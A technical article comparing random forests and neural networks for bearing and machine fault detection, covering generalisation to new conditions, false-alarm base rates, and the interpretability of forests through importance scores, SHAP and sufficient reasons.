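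Feature-based models did better than networks on four of the seven tasks with a group left out: the two hydraulic tasks, the carbon-fibre plate and, by elimination, the axis, where no method worked. They came a close second on the other three. The best feature-based models reached 97% on the valve and 85% on the accumulator, but the worst of the 70 combinations scored about 60 percentage points lower. An engineer with no data from the new condition could easily choose a bad combination. The networks were also at a disadvantage, because each training run was limited to one minute.

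Knap and colleagues tested models, including a random forest, at a machine speed absent from training. They trained on Paderborn recordings at 1,500 revolutions a minute and tested at 900, with the same bearings at both speeds. Apart from the speed, the test condition matched one of the training conditions. The table gives macro-F1 for this change in speed and three other changes.

| Change between training and test | Forest | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
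| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed, from 1,500 to 900 a minute | 0.397 | 0.491 | 0.197 | 0.553 |
| From artificial damage to real wear | 0.463 | 0.519 | 0.634 | 0.639 |
| New Paderborn bearings | 0.282 | 0.268 | 0.355 | 0.343 |
| Sampling rate, from 12 to 48 kHz | 0.232 | 0.233 | 0.226 | 0.242 |

Speed is so disruptive because the frequency of a fault's vibrations changes with it. If a damaged outer race knocks 3.6 times per turn of the shaft, it knocks 90 times a second at 1,500 revolutions a minute and 54 times a second at 900. Knap and colleagues' features included the centre and spread of the frequency spectrum, which can move with speed. A cut-off that a tree learned at the higher speed may therefore be wrong at the lower one, and a forest cannot extrapolate to values outside its training data. Small changes in speed do little harm. In the Case Western load test, the forest scored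 0.99 although the motor turned about 1% slower than at any time in training.

An engineer can reduce the problem by measuring frequencies in multiples of the shaft speed. The forest that Vieira and colleagues tested had such features, while Knap and colleagues used general-purpose ones. This may be one reason forests did better in the Vieira study.

The convolutional network, which took the raw signal, beat the forest under all six changes that Knap and colleagues tried, though sometimes by only 0.01. Each of these results comes from a single training run. When the researchers retrained the network on the new-speed task from three random starting points, it averaged 0.537, still well ahead of the forest.

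Studies disagree about which family's scores drop more. Goodarzi and colleagues found an advantage for small feature-based models, Vieira and colleagues found a tie, and Knap and colleagues found that the forest did worse. BeyondArena's grouped tests on general tabular data also favoured tuned networks. In the one study that measured both families on the Case Western data with old and new bearings, their scores fell sharply and by nearly the same amount. The variety of machines in the training data and the choice of features seem to matter more than the choice between forests and networks.

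### One faulty window in 10,000

Even a score that holds on new machines can be misleading if faults are much rarer in use than in the test. Abburi and colleagues cut the Case Western recordings into 4,215 faulty windows and 210 normal ones, so 95% were faulty. In a working plant, normal windows far outnumber faulty ones.

If one window in 10,000 is faulty, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false alarm rate will catch 99 of the 100 faulty windows in a million. It will also raise false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 normal windows, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or 0.98%, will be real.

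In general, if a share π of the windows is faulty, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

If one window in 10,000 is faulty, half the alarms will be real only if the false alarm rate falls to about that fraction (π) times the recall, or roughly one in 10,000. Detectors tested on new bearings had far higher rates. With the threshold set to catch 90% of faults, the forest of Vieira and colleagues had false alarm rates of 27% for inner-race faults, 35% for ball faults and 42% for outer-race faults on the Case Western data. The lowest rate for any fault was 6.5%, from the network on inner-race faults in the Ottawa data. That network would still raise about 725 false alarms for every real one. These rates count alarms on bearings with a different fault as false, so the rate on healthy bearings alone could be higher or lower.

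Neighbouring windows are nearly identical, which is why random splits leak, so a healthy window that triggers a false alarm probably has neighbours that do the same. Waiting for several suspicious windows in a row therefore prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent. With independent errors, requiring three windows would cut a 1% false alarm rate to one in a million.

### Accuracy, weights and thresholds

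Accuracy gives a missed fault and a false alarm equal weight, and when faults are rare, missing them barely lowers the score. The table compares three hypothetical detectors on a million windows with 100 faults, and measures the harm from errors in units of one false alarm.

| Detector | False alarms | Missed faults | Accuracy | Cost if a miss costs 500 | Cost if a miss costs 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
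| 99% recall, 1% false alarm rate | 9,999 | 1 | 99.000% | 10,499 | 14,999 |
| 80% recall, 0.01% false alarm rate | 100 | 20 | 99.988% | 10,100 | 100,100 |
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 100 | 99.990% | 50,000 | 500,000 |

The silent detector has the highest accuracy and the highest cost. The other two cost about the same when a miss costs 500, but the one with more false alarms costs far less when a miss costs 5,000.

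A real forest showed the same weakness on recordings of bearings run until they failed. In tests by Abburi and colleagues, it was 93.6% accurate on new bearings, but its average recall over the two classes was only 55.7%. If it classified nearly every normal window correctly, it caught only about 11% of the failure windows. Naive Bayes had an average recall of 97.7% on the same features. Abburi and colleagues list balanced class weights for two of their other models but not for the forest, so its default class weights may partly explain its low recall.

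Class weighting makes each faulty window count more during training. In a node with 99 normal windows and one faulty window, the Gini impurity is about 0.02, so another split can reduce it only slightly. If the faulty window counts 99 times, the impurity rises to 0.5, and a split that separates that window can reduce it much more.

Resampling changes the rows instead. The engineer can discard normal rows, copy faulty ones, which adds no variety, or create artificial faults that lie between real ones. A forest wastes fewer normal rows if each tree gets all 100 faulty rows and a different random 100 of the normal ones, because 500 trees then use up to 50,000 normal rows. The engineer must split the data before resampling, or copies of one fault may end up in both training and test sets.

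Weighting and resampling both distort the forest's scores. If a faulty window counts 99 times, odds of 1 to 99 become even odds, so a score of 0.5 corresponds roughly to a true probability of 1%. Anyone who applies a threshold calculated from costs must first convert the scores back. If the forest already ranks the windows well, it is simpler to leave the training data alone and lower the threshold. Weighting and resampling are more useful when the trees have not learned to separate the faults at all.

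### False alerts in aircraft maintenance

Airlines use predictive maintenance systems to find parts that are about to fail. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that maintenance companies were changing their strategies to balance accuracy against risk.

When faults are rare, false alarms can wear away technicians' trust in a detection system. Suppose an airline makes 1,000 flights a day, a system scores one component after each flight, and the component has a fault on one flight in 10,000. At a 1% false alarm rate, technicians get about ten false alerts a day and one real alert every ten days. After inspecting a hundred sound parts, they may well pay less attention to the next alert, even if it is real.

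Makers respond partly by changing which alerts reach the technician. Boeing says it adjusts the logic and frequency of alerts in its aircraft health monitoring service (AHM) to reduce clutter. It also checks whether acting on an alert resolved the condition. This check helps to estimate precision, but it cannot reveal faults that caused no alert, so a company could improve its estimated precision by raising the alert threshold and missing more faults.

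### A fair comparison

A test that can support a choice between a forest and a network needs the following steps.

1. Split the data before cutting recordings into windows, and keep everything from one bearing on the same side. If the detector is meant for new machines, keep whole machines together.
2. Use only training data to scale features, select them, resample rows and set the alarm threshold. Tune the models on grouped splits as well.
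3. Give both models the engineered features and, where possible, the raw signal. Spend similar effort on tuning each, and include a simple baseline such as logistic regression, which beat the forest on new bearings in both of Knap and colleagues' datasets.
4. Repeat the test with many different groups held out, and train each network from several random starting points. Report the spread as well as the average.
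5. Test separately for each change expected in use, such as a new speed, load or sensor.
6. Report recall at a false alarm rate that operators can tolerate, and calculate precision from the fault rate expected in the plant. State the number of false alarms per machine per month.

The test also needs enough independent cases. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent normal windows, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 independent windows, and neighbouring windows do not count as independent. Recall is harder to establish because each faulty bearing is only one case, however many windows it supplies. Vieira and colleagues used 18 faulty bearings from the Case Western data. If a detector caught all 18, the engineer could be 95% confident only that its recall was above about 85%.

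## Is a random forest interpretable?

A random forest as a whole is not interpretable, because nobody can follow hundreds of deep trees at once. A person can read each test in it, and importance scores can summarise which features it relies on. These scores are useful for finding mistakes in the data, but they are easy to misread when sensors are correlated, and they do not identify the cause of a fault.

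### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Engineers who call a model interpretable may mean quite different things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, drew distinctions that researchers still use:

- A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- It is decomposable if each input, number and step makes sense on its own.
- A model that is neither may still have a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training. Such an explanation can be useful without showing how the model works.

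Lipton also asks whether people understand the training procedure. A forest does well on this criterion because its training has four steps and its error levels off as the engineer adds trees. Nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem. An assessor can check how an engineer built a forest much more easily than how the forest reached a particular decision.

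### One tree and 500 trees

A decision tree of depth 4 is simulatable because it fits on one page and a technician can trace any alarm through four conditions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its decision trees for this reason. A random forest of 500 trees, each 12 levels deep, is far too large for anyone to trace.

| | One tree, depth 4 | 500 trees, depth 12 |
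| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests in the model, at most | 15 | 2,047,500 |
| Tests behind one decision, at most | 4 | 6,000 |

At one second per test, checking the 6,000 tests behind a single alarm would take 100 minutes. But many of the tests overlap. If one path requires vibration above 5 and another requires it above 5.2, only the stricter limit matters. With 36 features, the tests reduce to at most 72 limits, an upper and a lower one for each feature, and every window inside those limits gets the same votes. However, the limits would usually be very tight, such as vibration between 6.31 and 6.34, so they describe that one window more than the fault. They also don't show which features the alarm depended on.

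Suppose an engineer asks whether an alarm would stay on if vibration and temperature kept their values and all the other features could take any value. An algorithm can always answer this quickly for a single tree, but Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that no algorithm can do so in every case for an ensemble of trees, assuming P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. The difficulty remains if the trees are shallower, but not if there are only a few of them. These results concern the worst case, and a particular forest may be easier to analyse. They still suggest that someone who wants an explainable forest should reduce the number of trees before reducing their depth.

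A forest is only partly decomposable. "Vibration above 5" makes sense by itself, but its effect depends on the tests above it in the tree, and that tree has only one of 500 votes. The features must also be meaningful, and Lipton points out that anonymous or highly engineered ones are not. For example, nobody outside Scania can interpret a test on one of its coded truck features, even in a tiny tree. Lipton adds that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

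### Breiman's grades

Breiman, who gave the random forest its usual form, did not think it was interpretable. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

Breiman had seen how well people could read a tree. In the late 1970s he studied delays in criminal trials and presented a large decision tree to a group of Colorado judges. One of its tests separated District N, which had longer delays, from the other districts. Breiman didn't comment on this test, but as he left he heard one judge tell another that he had known the people in District N were dragging their feet.

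The A+ needs a qualification, because a tree is only one of many accounts of the data that are about equally accurate. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error.

Breiman argued that the aim is accurate information about how the inputs relate to the outcome, and that a readable model is only one way to get it. He used data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements each. Logistic regression, which doctors find readable, had an error rate of 17.4%, and a forest had 12.3%. The regression's coefficients pointed to measurements 7 and 11, but a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting that every patient survives (20.6%). The forest's importance scores pointed to measurements 12 and 17, and a forest that used either one alone had an error rate of only 14.3%.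 In this small dataset, the forest's importance scores were more informative than the regression's coefficients, even though the regression is the more readable model.

### Should anyone explain a black box?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She lists random forests alongside deep networks as complex classifiers. She mainly criticizes explanation models, which are simpler models that imitate the black box.

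Rudin argues that if the simpler model imitated the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. Otherwise the simpler model is wrong in some cases, and a user who knows that it agrees with the black box 90% of the time does not know which explanations to trust. An imitation can also use different features from the original. For example, journalists fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending, and their model used race. Rudin replies that COMPAS itself may depend only on features such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

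She also denies that readable models are usually less accurate on tabular data with meaningful features. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated.

Philosophers have defended imperfect explanations by comparing them with scientific models. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses the example of the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas molecules do not interact. Although this assumption is false, a student who learns the law understands gases better. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise argues that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth.

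The evidence from medicine on whether explanations help is mixed. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced it. It also cites studies in which explanations made people rely on the AI too much, or reduced the combined accuracy of the person and the AI.

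The main weakness of the comparison with gases is that physicists know at which pressures and temperatures the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, while an engineer rarely knows where an explanation of a forest does. If the engineer has time to test an explanation before using it, an imperfect one may be good enough. Rudin's argument is stronger for an operator who has to act on a single explanation within minutes.

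Rudin's criticism applies only partly to importance scores. They measure the forest itself instead of imitating it, so they don't have to be wrong in the way an imitation does. But she also objects that explanations leave out too much, which is true of importance scores. An engineer cannot tell from a high score for temperature whether heat or cold sets off the alarm, or at what level. Rudin suggests calling many such methods "summaries of predictions".

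### Mean decrease in impurity

Most random forest software can report two kinds of importance. Mean decrease in impurity, also called Gini importance, adds up how much each feature's tests reduced the Gini impurity while the trees were growing:

MDI(j) = (1/B) Σ (nₜ/N) ΔGₜ

The sum covers every node t that tests feature j, in all B trees. Here nₜ is the number of rows that reached the node, N is the number in the tree's sample, and ΔGₜ is the drop in impurity. In the earlier example, the split "vibration above 5" cut the impurity of all 100 windows from 0.32 to 0.11, which adds 0.21 to the sum for vibration. Suppose a temperature test then perfectly separates the 18 windows in the high-vibration branch, whose impurity is 0.20. This adds only 0.18 × 0.20, or about 0.04, to the sum for temperature, because so few windows reached the node.

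The score takes almost no extra computation, since the software computes these drops anyway. But it favours features with many possible values. A feature with two categories can split the rows in only one way, a continuous reading with 120 different values in 119 ways, and a feature with 20 unordered categories in 524,287 ways. With so many possible splits, some will look good by luck, and this raises the feature's score because the calculation uses the training rows.

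Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) demonstrated this in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, using simulated tables of 120 rows and five features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None was related to the outcome, so all five should have scored the same. Over 1,000 tables, Gini importance was strongly biased toward the continuous feature and those with many categories. In a fault table, it could rank a useless temperature reading above an on/off valve signal that matters.

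Software can largely correct this bias. Strobl and colleagues recommend choosing tests differently and drawing samples without replacement. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) developed a corrected impurity score that is almost as fast to compute as the original.

Correlation between features can also make impurity scores misleading. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) reports simulations in which only some features affected the outcome. Those features had the highest impurity scores when all features were independent or equally correlated. When some features were more strongly correlated than others, features with no effect on the outcome scored highest, on average over 1,000 runs.

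### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when a feature's values no longer belong to the right rows. For each tree, the software takes the out-of-bag rows, counts the correct predictions, shuffles feature j among those rows and counts again:

PI(j) = (1/B) Σ (correct before shuffling − correct after shuffling) / (out-of-bag rows)

The sum covers all B trees. Another common version shuffles the column in a separate test set and compares the accuracy of the whole forest's vote before and after shuffling. The two versions can give very different results when sensors duplicate each other.

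In the 2007 simulations by Strobl and colleagues, useless features had permutation scores close to zero on average, regardless of how many categories they had. The scores of features with many categories varied more from one run to the next, so a single run could still make a useless feature look important.

### Two thermometers on one bearing

Suppose faults heat a bearing, and two thermometers, A and B, sit side by side on its housing and give nearly identical readings. Half the test windows are faulty. Either thermometer alone is enough to classify every window correctly, while a vibration feature classifies 95% correctly. For simplicity, suppose each of the forest's 500 trees uses only one feature, with 200 using A, 200 using B and 100 using vibration.

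Shuffling A gives half the windows a temperature from the wrong class. On those windows, the 200 trees that use A vote wrongly and the 200 that use B still vote correctly. The vibration trees break the tie and are right 95% of the time, so the forest misclassifies only 2.5% of all windows.

| Column shuffled | Accuracy of the forest | Drop in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 0 |
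| Thermometer A | 97.5% | 2.5 |
| Thermometer B | 97.5% | 2.5 |
| Vibration | 100% | 0 |
| A and B together, keeping each pair of readings intact | 50% | 50 |

The forest is perfect and depends almost entirely on temperature, but an engineer who shuffled one column at a time would conclude that no column matters much. Averaging the drop in accuracy over individual trees gives a different result. Shuffling A reduces the accuracy of the 200 trees that use it from 100% to 50%, so A scores 20 points. B also scores 20, and vibration scores 9.

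This happens with real data too. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a tutorial for a widely used machine-learning library, trains a forest on measurements of breast tumours. The forest is about 97% accurate on test data, yet shuffling suggests that no feature is important.

Correlated measurements do not always hide each other's importance. Measurements 12 and 17 in the hepatitis data were highly correlated, and both still ranked at the top. *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025), which tests a forest variant that also uses links between cases, reports that permutation importance worked well in simulations with correlated features.

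Correlation can also make a feature look more important than it is. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) simulated twelve features, four of them strongly correlated with one another. One of the four had no effect of its own, but trees split on it in place of the others, so its importance, computed tree by tree, was too high.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose, according to *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*. In genetics, for example, a marker that is only near the relevant gene is still useful for finding it. Similarly, an engineer looking for a damaged part may want every sensor near it to score highly, but an engineer deciding which sensors to buy would not.

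### Remedies and their costs

Shuffling one thermometer's readings also creates rows that cannot occur, such as one with A at 95 degrees and B, right beside it, at 40. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a test for biased importance scores, warns that the result then reflects how the forest treats unrealistic data. Several methods avoid this problem, but they measure different things.

**Conditional permutation** shuffles A only among rows where B is similar. Strobl and colleagues form these groups from the cut-offs already in each tree. Another method, which *Exploring the neuromagnetic signatures of cognitive decline* applies to brain recordings, predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the part the prediction missed. Both methods measure what A adds once the other features are known. In the 2008 simulations, conditional permutation greatly reduced the excess importance of correlated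 features but did not eliminate it. It does not help with the two thermometers, because neither adds anything to the other and both would score about zero. It also takes extra computation, and someone has to decide which features to condition on.

**Dropping and refitting** removes a column, grows a new forest and compares its accuracy with the original's. This avoids impossible rows, but it requires a new forest for each feature and measures how well a forest can do without the column, not how much the original relies on it. If A were dropped, the new forest would use B and lose no accuracy. If both thermometers were dropped, it would use vibration and lose only 5 points, compared with 50 when both columns were shuffled.

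Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, improve on this by removing every other feature correlated with the one being scored, then comparing a forest that has that feature with one that does not. Each thermometer would score 5 points, the difference between 100% and 95%. They tried the method on seven measurements of wheat kernels, including area, perimeter and compactness, which is calculated from the other two. The ordinary score for compactness was nearly zero, and the corrected one was small but positive. The scores for area and perimeter rose substantially. Nobody knows the true importances, so Zhou and colleagues judged these corrections by what people know about wheat. The method needs two forests per feature, or 600 for a table with 300 features.

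**Grouping sensors** treats A and B as one unit. The engineer can shuffle them together, as in the last row of the table, or keep one sensor from each group, as the scikit-learn tutorial does. This takes little computation, but the score then applies to the whole group, and someone has to choose the groups. Zhou and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the wheat measurements into separate groups, and it put the length of the kernel's groove with the length of the kernel. Groove length is also strongly related to area and perimeter, which were in another group, so its importance was still hidden. The researchers also found that shuffling three or more features at once lowered accuracy more than removing them did.

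Grouping is the natural choice for two thermometers on one housing, because the engineer already knows they measure the same thing. Whichever method the engineer picks, the ranking should stay the same when the forest is regrown with a different random seed. If it changes, the forest needs more trees.

### What importance can do for an engineer

Importance scores are most useful for finding mistakes. If a recording number or a product's serial number ranks near the top, the forest is probably relying on leaked information. An importance ranking would probably have exposed the product number in Yang and Wang's forest.

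Comparing importance scores on test windows from the training bearings with scores on windows from new bearings can expose subtler leaks. A feature that identifies individual bearings will look important on the training bearings, but shuffling it on new bearings should barely reduce accuracy and may even improve it.

A score of zero can reveal a disconnected sensor or a column that the preparation software filled with a constant, but it is not enough reason to remove a sensor. An engineer who discarded both thermometers because each scored only 2.5 points would lose the best information in the table. Discarding even one would leave no backup if the other failed.

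Shuffling A roughly imitates a thermometer that gives plausible but wrong readings. The 2.5-point drop shows that the forest can tolerate such a failure, and the 50-point drop shows what would happen if a shared cable corrupted both readings. To test the effect of drift or a stuck value, the engineer can insert that fault into the test data and measure the accuracy.

### Importance and cause

Suppose a controller speeds up a cooling fan whenever a bearing runs hot. The fan's current will be a good sign of bearing damage, and a forest may rank it as the most important input. But the fan did not cause the damage, and switching it off would make the damage worse. Lipton describes a real case of this kind, in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. They did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively.

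A more accurate model or a better importance score would not solve this problem. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that accuracy tests compare a model's predictions with what happened, while tests of an explanation compare it with the model. Neither kind of test shows whether the model reaches its answer the way the real system produces the outcome. Oh and Jin argue that this holds even for a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation.

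Oh and Jin accept that explanations can supply hypotheses worth investigating, provided evidence from outside the model supports them. For the hot bearing, an engineer could get that evidence by inspecting the raceway, or changing the fan speed on a test rig and checking whether the vibration changes.

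## Can a forest's alarms be explained better than a network's?

Software can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed to a forest's alarm, but it usually has to approximate this for a deep network. However, the calculation is exact only as a description of the model, and there is little evidence that it helps operators more than an explanation of a network would. In controlled experiments, explanations helped factory workers catch an AI's mistakes but made fraud analysts more confident without making them more accurate.

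### Dividing an alarm between two sensors

An importance score describes a whole dataset, so it doesn't show an operator why a particular alarm sounded. SHAP explains one prediction at a time. It takes the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output, and divides that difference among the features. The shares are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a payoff among cooperating players.

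Take a detector with two sensors, A and B, whose output is the estimated probability of a fault.

| Sensors known | Expected output |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.9 |

The two sensors together raise the output by 0.8. If A becomes known first, it adds 0.4, and B then adds another 0.4. If B becomes known first, it adds 0.2, and A then adds 0.6. Averaged over the two orders, A's share is 0.5 and B's is 0.3. Each share equals what the sensor adds by itself plus half of the 0.2 that appears only when both are known.

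For d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The sum is hard to compute because the number of sets doubles with each added feature, reaching about 69 billion with 36 features.

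### Exact values for trees, estimates for networks

TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for trees, avoids trying every set of features. A forest's output is the average of its trees' outputs, so a feature's Shapley value for the forest is the average of its values for the individual trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) points out that within a tree, only the features on the path to a leaf matter for that leaf. The algorithm in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) goes down each tree and tracks the proportion of feature sets that would lead to each leaf.

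For T trees with L leaves each and depth D, the running time is proportional to TLD². A forest of 500 trees, each 12 levels deep with the maximum of 4,096 leaves, takes roughly 300 million basic steps per alarm, which is fast enough for an operator's screen.

Networks in general have no such shortcut. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, tests a sample of the feature sets and fits a weighted linear formula to the results. DeepSHAP passes contributions backwards through a network's layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes DeepSHAP as exact for linear models and a few other special cases, and as a heuristic for more complex networks.

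The forest's advantage is smaller when the data has few features. Six features have only 64 subsets, so a program can try them all for any model, including a network.

### What "exact" leaves open

Neither kind of model can produce v(S) until someone decides what to do about the unknown features. TreeSHAP offers two treatments:

- The path-dependent version follows the usual branch when a test uses a known feature. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that took each one.
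- The interventional version fills in the unknown features from a set of background rows, runs the model on each combination and averages the outputs. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains why this is also fast. For any one background row, a leaf counts only if certain features come from the alarm and certain others from the background row, so a simple formula gives each feature's share.

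The choice can change which sensor gets the most credit. Imagine 100 training windows, of which 20 are both hot and vibrating strongly, 20 are only hot, 5 are only vibrating and 55 are neither. Only the first 20 are faulty. One tree tests heat and then vibration, another tests them in the reverse order, and both give the same answer for every window. A random forest may well contain both trees, because the random subsets sometimes leave out the better feature at the first node. The credit for a window that is hot and vibrating is as follows.

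| Method | Heat | Vibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests heat first | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests vibration first | 0.125 | 0.675 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.325 | 0.475 |

Each row adds up to 0.8, this window's output of 1 minus the average of 0.2, so all three are exact. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, constructed a similar pair of trees and proved that interventional values depend only on the model's inputs and outputs, so two trees that always agree get the same explanation.

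The path-dependent version goes wrong because it implicitly treats the feature at each split as independent of the others, according to *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022). In the example, 20 of the 25 vibrating windows are hot, so a window known to vibrate has an 80% chance of being hot. The tree that tests heat first still uses 40%, the share of all windows that are hot. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) classed ordinary TreeSHAP as a conditional method, one that takes such relationships into account, but Filom and colleagues showed that TreeSHAP does not estimate the conditional values even on very large datasets.

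The interventional version, like shuffling, can create rows that cannot occur. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, but a small background set makes the values less accurate. The choice of rows also affects what the values measure. If the background rows are healthy windows from the same pump, the values show how this window differs from that pump's normal operation. If they come from the whole fleet, the values may mostly show how the pump differs from other pumps.

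TreeSHAP values explain the forest's output, not the condition of the machine. If a thermometer on a cool bearing drifts upwards and the forest raises an alarm, TreeSHAP will correctly attribute the alarm to the temperature reading, even though the bearing is still cool.

### Readings that settle the decision

A sufficient reason shows whether an alarm would persist if one of the readings changed, which Shapley values do not show. It is a minimal set of readings that guarantees the model's decision whatever values the other features take, so dropping any one reading from the set would lose the guarantee.

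In a forest of three small trees, one tree might vote "faulty" if the temperature is above 80 degrees, one if vibration is above 5 and one if noise is above 70 decibels. When a window exceeds all three limits, any two of the readings are enough to keep the majority, so the alarm has three sufficient reasons, each with two readings. In larger forests, one reason may need all five of its readings while another needs only two.

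Sufficient reasons are hard to compute for forests. Bassan and colleagues' proof, described in the previous section, is about checking whether some readings fix the decision. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) shows that a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, can do this check. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is even harder.

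Methods based on such solvers usually produce one reason at a time. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, instead convert the whole forest into logical circuits, from which they can list every reason:

1. Write each tree as a formula that is true when the tree votes "faulty".
2. Feed the formulas into a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators. Each comparator takes two formulas and produces two new ones, "at least one is true" and "both are true".
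3. Pick the output that represents a majority. With seven trees, the fourth output is true exactly when at least four of them vote "faulty".
4. Build the result as decision graphs, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. The software can then work out the reasons for any decision efficiently.

Tests of the method used 19 public datasets and forests of 9 to 100 trees, none more than four levels deep. Building the graphs took from half a second to 53 minutes per class, but they only have to be built once. Listing all the sufficient reasons for a decision then took less than a second on 15 of the datasets.

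The number of reasons for each decision may be a bigger obstacle than the computing time. On 13 datasets, a decision had fewer than seven reasons on average. On the other six, all with at least 13 features, the average ranged from 29 to 761. The highest average came from a forest of only 16 trees on 34 features, about as many features as a typical vibration table has. No operator can read 761 reasons, and showing just one would hide the alternatives.

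Ji and Darwiche also counted how many features would have to change to flip a decision. The average was below two on every dataset, although the changes could be of any size. A single faulty sensor could therefore flip many of these decisions.

This kind of guarantee is an advantage of forests, because the method relies on trees making a limited number of simple tests. So far the method covers forests whose trees are much shallower than the unpruned ones engineers normally grow.

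### A fidelity score that favoured the network

One direct comparison seems to contradict the forest's advantage. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) trained a random forest and a small network to detect faults in an electrical power system. Their fidelity measure was meant to capture how well the SHAP values reflect the model, and their stability measure how little those values change when the input changes slightly.

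| | Random forest | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test accuracy | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| AUC | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SHAP fidelity | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| SHAP stability | 0.987 | 0.998 |

The dataset has 12,001 rows, 46% of them faults, and each row gives the current and voltage in three phases. Nanduri and colleagues do not state where the readings came from, what share they kept for testing or how many separate faults they cover. The voltages swing between about −0.66 and +0.66, which suggests that each row is one instant of an alternating wave. If so, a random split would put readings from the same fault in both the training and test sets, and the accuracies may be a poor guide to performance on faults from a different day or a different line.

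The fidelity measure is a bigger problem. It is

1 − (mean squared difference between the model's output and the base value plus all SHAP values) / (variance of the output).

This tests only whether the values add up to the right total. In the example of sensors A and B, giving A the whole 0.8 and B nothing would still score 1.00. Correct TreeSHAP values add up by construction, so a forest explained with TreeSHAP should also score 1.00, apart from rounding. Trees don't need an approximation, so the 0.985 is more likely to come from how Nanduri and colleagues calculated or compared the values than from the difficulty of approximating a forest, which is the cause they give.

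The order reversed on the second dataset, which covers the energy use of 2,503 buildings. The forest's fidelity was 0.999 and the network's was 0.998. The forest was also far more stable, at 0.982 against the network's 0.719. I would not use either dataset's results to choose between the models.

The study gives SHAP values for two of the network's predictions, a normal row it classified correctly and a fault it missed. In both cases the values added up to −0.45, which lowered the estimated probability of a fault from a base of 0.445 to about zero. An operator could not have told from the totals which prediction was wrong. Nanduri and colleagues describe the values for the missed fault as pointing towards a fault, but they point away from one.

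### Heatmaps for networks that read signals

SHAP can explain a network that takes a table as input, but it is less suited to raw signals, where one reading out of thousands means little by itself. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024) reviews methods that better suit networks that take raw signals as input.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a network's output back through its layers, giving each unit a share, until every input has a relevance score. Researchers have applied it to images of how a vibration's frequencies change over time, to see which parts led to a diagnosis. Another study used it to find and remove redundant inputs, which improved accuracy on test data.

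Grad-CAM is designed for convolutional networks. It calculates how strongly the score for a class responds to each of a layer's filters, then combines the filters' outputs into a heatmap of the input. A frequency-domain version shows which frequencies mattered, even if the network was trained on the raw time signal. Ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps can be blurry because deeper layers have lower resolution, but a variant that combines several layers picked out the repeated knocks of a damaged part and its characteristic fault frequencies.

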